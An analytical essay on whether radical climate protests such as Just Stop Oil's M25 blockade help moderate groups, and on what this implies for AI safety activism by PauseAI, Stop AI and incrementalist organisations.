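### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing its gantries. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,741 people the Friday before, then 1,415 of them again after the blockade. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the research in a journal in 2024.

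The researchers found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, and to support it more. The link was statistically significant. Over the same fortnight, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase that Social Change Lab estimated at 1.75 million people.

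Just Stop Oil's blockade would account for only about a third of that rise, even if awareness of the group caused all the support associated with it. On the survey's scales, average awareness of the group rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.02 points, while support rose by 0.06.

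The rest may have come from COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which began the day before the blockade. People who follow the news closely would have heard more about both. Social Change Lab replies that, in that case, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have warmed to climate policies more than others did. Support for those policies did rise between the two surveys, which the researchers attribute largely to the summit, but it rose no more, and perhaps a little less, among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. People who were already cool towards Friends of the Earth tended to turn against climate policies as they heard more about the protesters, while its admirers tended to become more supportive. These shifts were weak, but they are a reason not to treat a moderate group's popularity as a measure of progress on the cause.

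### Why later studies disagree

The most serious challenge comes from a French preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Some read about a peaceful march, and others about activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The extreme protests did not increase support for a moderate climate group. If the researchers divided people evenly between the four protests and a comparison group, each group had about 1,600 people, easily enough to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson's team found.

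Moderates may have to distance themselves from radicals to benefit from them. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it. Support did not rise when they endorsed the radicals' actions. But distancing can't be the whole explanation, because the moderate groups in Simpson's experiments never mentioned the radicals and still benefited.

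Other results are closer to Simpson's. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), a student project at Stanford, summarises two experiments by Dasch and colleagues in Britain and the United States. In both, radical flanks could increase support for moderate groups, though the American result came with a qualification. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), a team led by Nylund gave 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain descriptions of either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The blockade put people off the activists involved, but the team found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement.

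Nearly all of these studies find that radical tactics make the radicals themselves unpopular, but their findings differ on how the tactics affect other groups and the cause. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* reports that, in a repeated survey of the same people in Germany, the share worried about climate change rose by 0.98 percentage points after marches and 1.62 after civil disobedience, though the gap between the two increases could be chance. In an experiment by Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), people disliked mass blockades, but reading about them made no significant difference to support for the activists' cause.

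Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies are done. In an experiment, people read a short, neutral paragraph about each group, but in ordinary life they learn about protests from journalists. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) treats slanted coverage as a separate influence on what people think of activists. A German researcher told Climate Matters' *Study of the month* that many outlets, especially on the right, had described climate protests in hostile and polarising language. Radical protests also affected how German news media portrayed moderate activists, according to *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, and a moderate group can't benefit much from contrast if newspapers don't distinguish it from the radical one.

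Opinion surveys also don't measure how governments react. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that several countries have passed stricter protest laws in response to climate activism. Those laws also apply to protests by moderate groups.

### How PauseAI thinks it helps

Da Rui and Fournes argue that PauseAI is useful because politicians who already agree with it will not act until organised voters make it safe for them. This argument doesn't depend on the group seeming extreme. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares these politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money in a year when everybody does, but not if they lose it alone. The first politician to call for a pause takes a similar risk alone, and a visible movement would mean she no longer did.

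They list five conditions for a pause. The public must want it enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty. Experts and officials must agree that it is the responsible course. Several major powers must have the political will, and someone must have prepared the technical and legal rules. Campaigners must be ready to turn a sudden event into action before attention moves on. PauseAI says it works on public demand, political will and readiness, and leaves expert agreement and the rules to scientists and policy organisations.

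Bill Moyer thought that movements tend to stall when one of four roles is missing or crowds out the rest. Besides organisers and reformers, a movement needs citizens, who understand the problem and make it normal to worry about it, and rebels, who defy authority to force the subject onto the public agenda. In AI safety, da Rui and Fournes count scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton among the citizens.

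Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI as the organiser, though many people would take it for the rebel because it holds protests. They say its marches exist to show politicians how many voters care and how much. They assign the rebel's role to groups that build on general hostility to AI, and they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence. Stop AI, whose members sit in doorways until the police come, also fits Moyer's description of the rebel.

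On this view PauseAI can be on either side of a flank effect, because it is more radical than Encode, which lobbies for transparency laws, but more moderate than Stop AI. It might gain from each Stop AI blockade if people can tell the two groups apart. Da Rui and Fournes plan to publicly dissociate themselves from anyone who advocates violence, which is roughly the approach the Austrian experiment's results would support.

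Da Rui and Fournes admit that Moyer's scheme is "a practitioner's heuristic, not a law". It would be hard to prove wrong, because someone can nearly always find a role that a failed movement had neglected. Their claim about politicians is easier to test, and there are cases on both sides. An MP's staffer told a PauseAI volunteer in Australia at their first meeting that no constituent had ever raised AI, which fits the claim. But one reader pointed to the "Fable ban", an American government action against an Anthropic model that came without any visible public demand. Fournes answered that a president can reverse such an action as quickly as he took it, and that only a durable treaty needs organised voters. Da Rui and Fournes also mention that governments restricted human cloning without a strong movement pushing for it. They think AI is different because companies and states stand to lose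 much more by stopping.

Another reader passed on a worry that a movement might gather support and then lose control of it. Reformers created the American Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways, but the railways arguably ended up using it against competitors. AI companies could similarly set up a "safety" consortium that forbids everybody else's research and exempts their own. Da Rui replied that a precise demand and a clear structure make a movement harder to take over, and a PauseAI director recalled that a colleague with experience of climate campaigning had spotted a similar risk within minutes. A precise demand helps, but PauseAI would have no seat in the negotiations over any treaty.

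### PauseAI's record

Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians respond to movements that have worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI does best on worthiness. Its German branch briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement supporting red lines. Eight members of the European Parliament came to its Brussels conference, where Brando Benifei, who helped write the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the act's code of practice towards conditional limits on development.

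There is also some evidence that PauseAI's supporters are committed, since around 200 people a month apply to volunteer and the French branch has more than a hundred paying members. Its numbers are still tiny. One French campaign sent about 1,000 emails to decision-makers, while around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. The movement's unity is also doubtful. PauseAI disowned PauseAI US's leaders a few months after da Rui and Fournes wrote, and a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

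PauseAI mostly reports activity, such as meetings held and letters sent. Its action most likely to have influenced a company is an open letter of August 2025, in which some 60 British politicians criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its promises about safety testing. DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a couple of months after the letter it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. DeepMind may have planned this anyway, but the timing makes some influence plausible. If the letter did have an effect, it helped secure outside testing, a goal that incrementalists share.

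All this has cost under $600,000 since 2023, while the industry's political network Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, at least 160 times as much. Da Rui and Fournes ask for $300,000 a year to keep PauseAI running and $3.5 million to expand in every area. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. He wrote that while asking for donations, when PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026, and its record so far doesn't show how it would grow with that much money.

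Growth at the present rate would be too slow for the plan. PauseAI's British branch says its protests have doubled in size about every seven months, and its London march of February 2026 drew 300 people. At that rate, a march at the end of 2028 would draw roughly 9,000. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by then. A march of a million would not happen until about the end of 2032. The plan therefore depends on a sudden shock that brings in far more people at once, and on PauseAI being ready for them.

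Some insiders already see a benefit. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, wrote that PauseAI had publicly challenged a well-known French sceptic in a way that organisations like CeSIA would have found difficult. The commenter was also puzzled that people who agree with a pause often seem unwilling to be associated with PauseAI, while the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI get far more support for similar demands.

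### Does it carry over to AI?

Social Change Lab has begun to study AI protest. Its 2025 report argued that social movements could be well suited to such a fast-changing technology. Transformer reported that the group's later research found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. Neither the argument nor the finding shows how Stop AI or PauseAI affects support for a moderate AI group, and none of the flank studies described above used AI groups.

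The historical evidence is weak. Stop AI's blockades began in October 2024, just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and three states have passed AI safety laws since. This is consistent with a positive flank effect, but also with legislators noticing how much more capable AI had become.

A radical group can make a moderate one look reasonable by contrast only if the public knows both. Before the M25 blockade, 87% of people in Social Change Lab's survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth has campaigned for half a century. Probably very few people could name METR or Encode. Someone who has heard of only one AI safety group, because the news showed its members being arrested, may assume it represents everyone who worries about AI. A blockade could therefore do more harm to AI safety than to the climate cause, though it could also do more good, because an obscure subject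 has more to gain from attention.

Many incrementalists in AI safety work for the companies that protesters picket, whereas Friends of the Earth has no staff inside Shell. After a blockade, a manager might find the company's safety team reasonable by comparison and listen to it more, or he might suspect some of its members of sympathising with the protesters and stop inviting the team to meetings. METR needs companies to let it test their models, and their willingness has little to do with whether the public likes METR. Opinion surveys therefore can't settle how a few dozen executives will respond to protests.

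Simpson and colleagues expected that opponents could weaken the benefit moderates get from radicals, or even reverse it, by persuading the public that the two groups were really one. Opponents of AI safety laws could point to real ties between the camps. The Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI and also campaigns for laws like SB 53. Kokotajlo wrote a plan that incrementalists took seriously and then joined the rally outside Anthropic. The two camps also argue with each other on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

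Moderates can respond by distancing themselves from radicals, as in the Austrian experiment, but incrementalists can't always do this honestly. An incrementalist who privately fears extinction and would welcome a pause can condemn a blockade, but she can't truthfully claim to share none of the protesters' beliefs.

Researchers could test much of this cheaply. They could repeat Simpson's design with Stop AI as the radical group and an audit campaign as the moderate one, using about 800 people in each condition for a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the original. Some participants could read about a chained door and others about the fire at Altman's gate. Some could read about the moderates a week later, to see whether the contrast lasts, and some could learn that the two groups share a donor. If support for the audit campaign fell among those who knew about the donor, incrementalists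 would have reason to consider who funds them as well as whom they are seen with.
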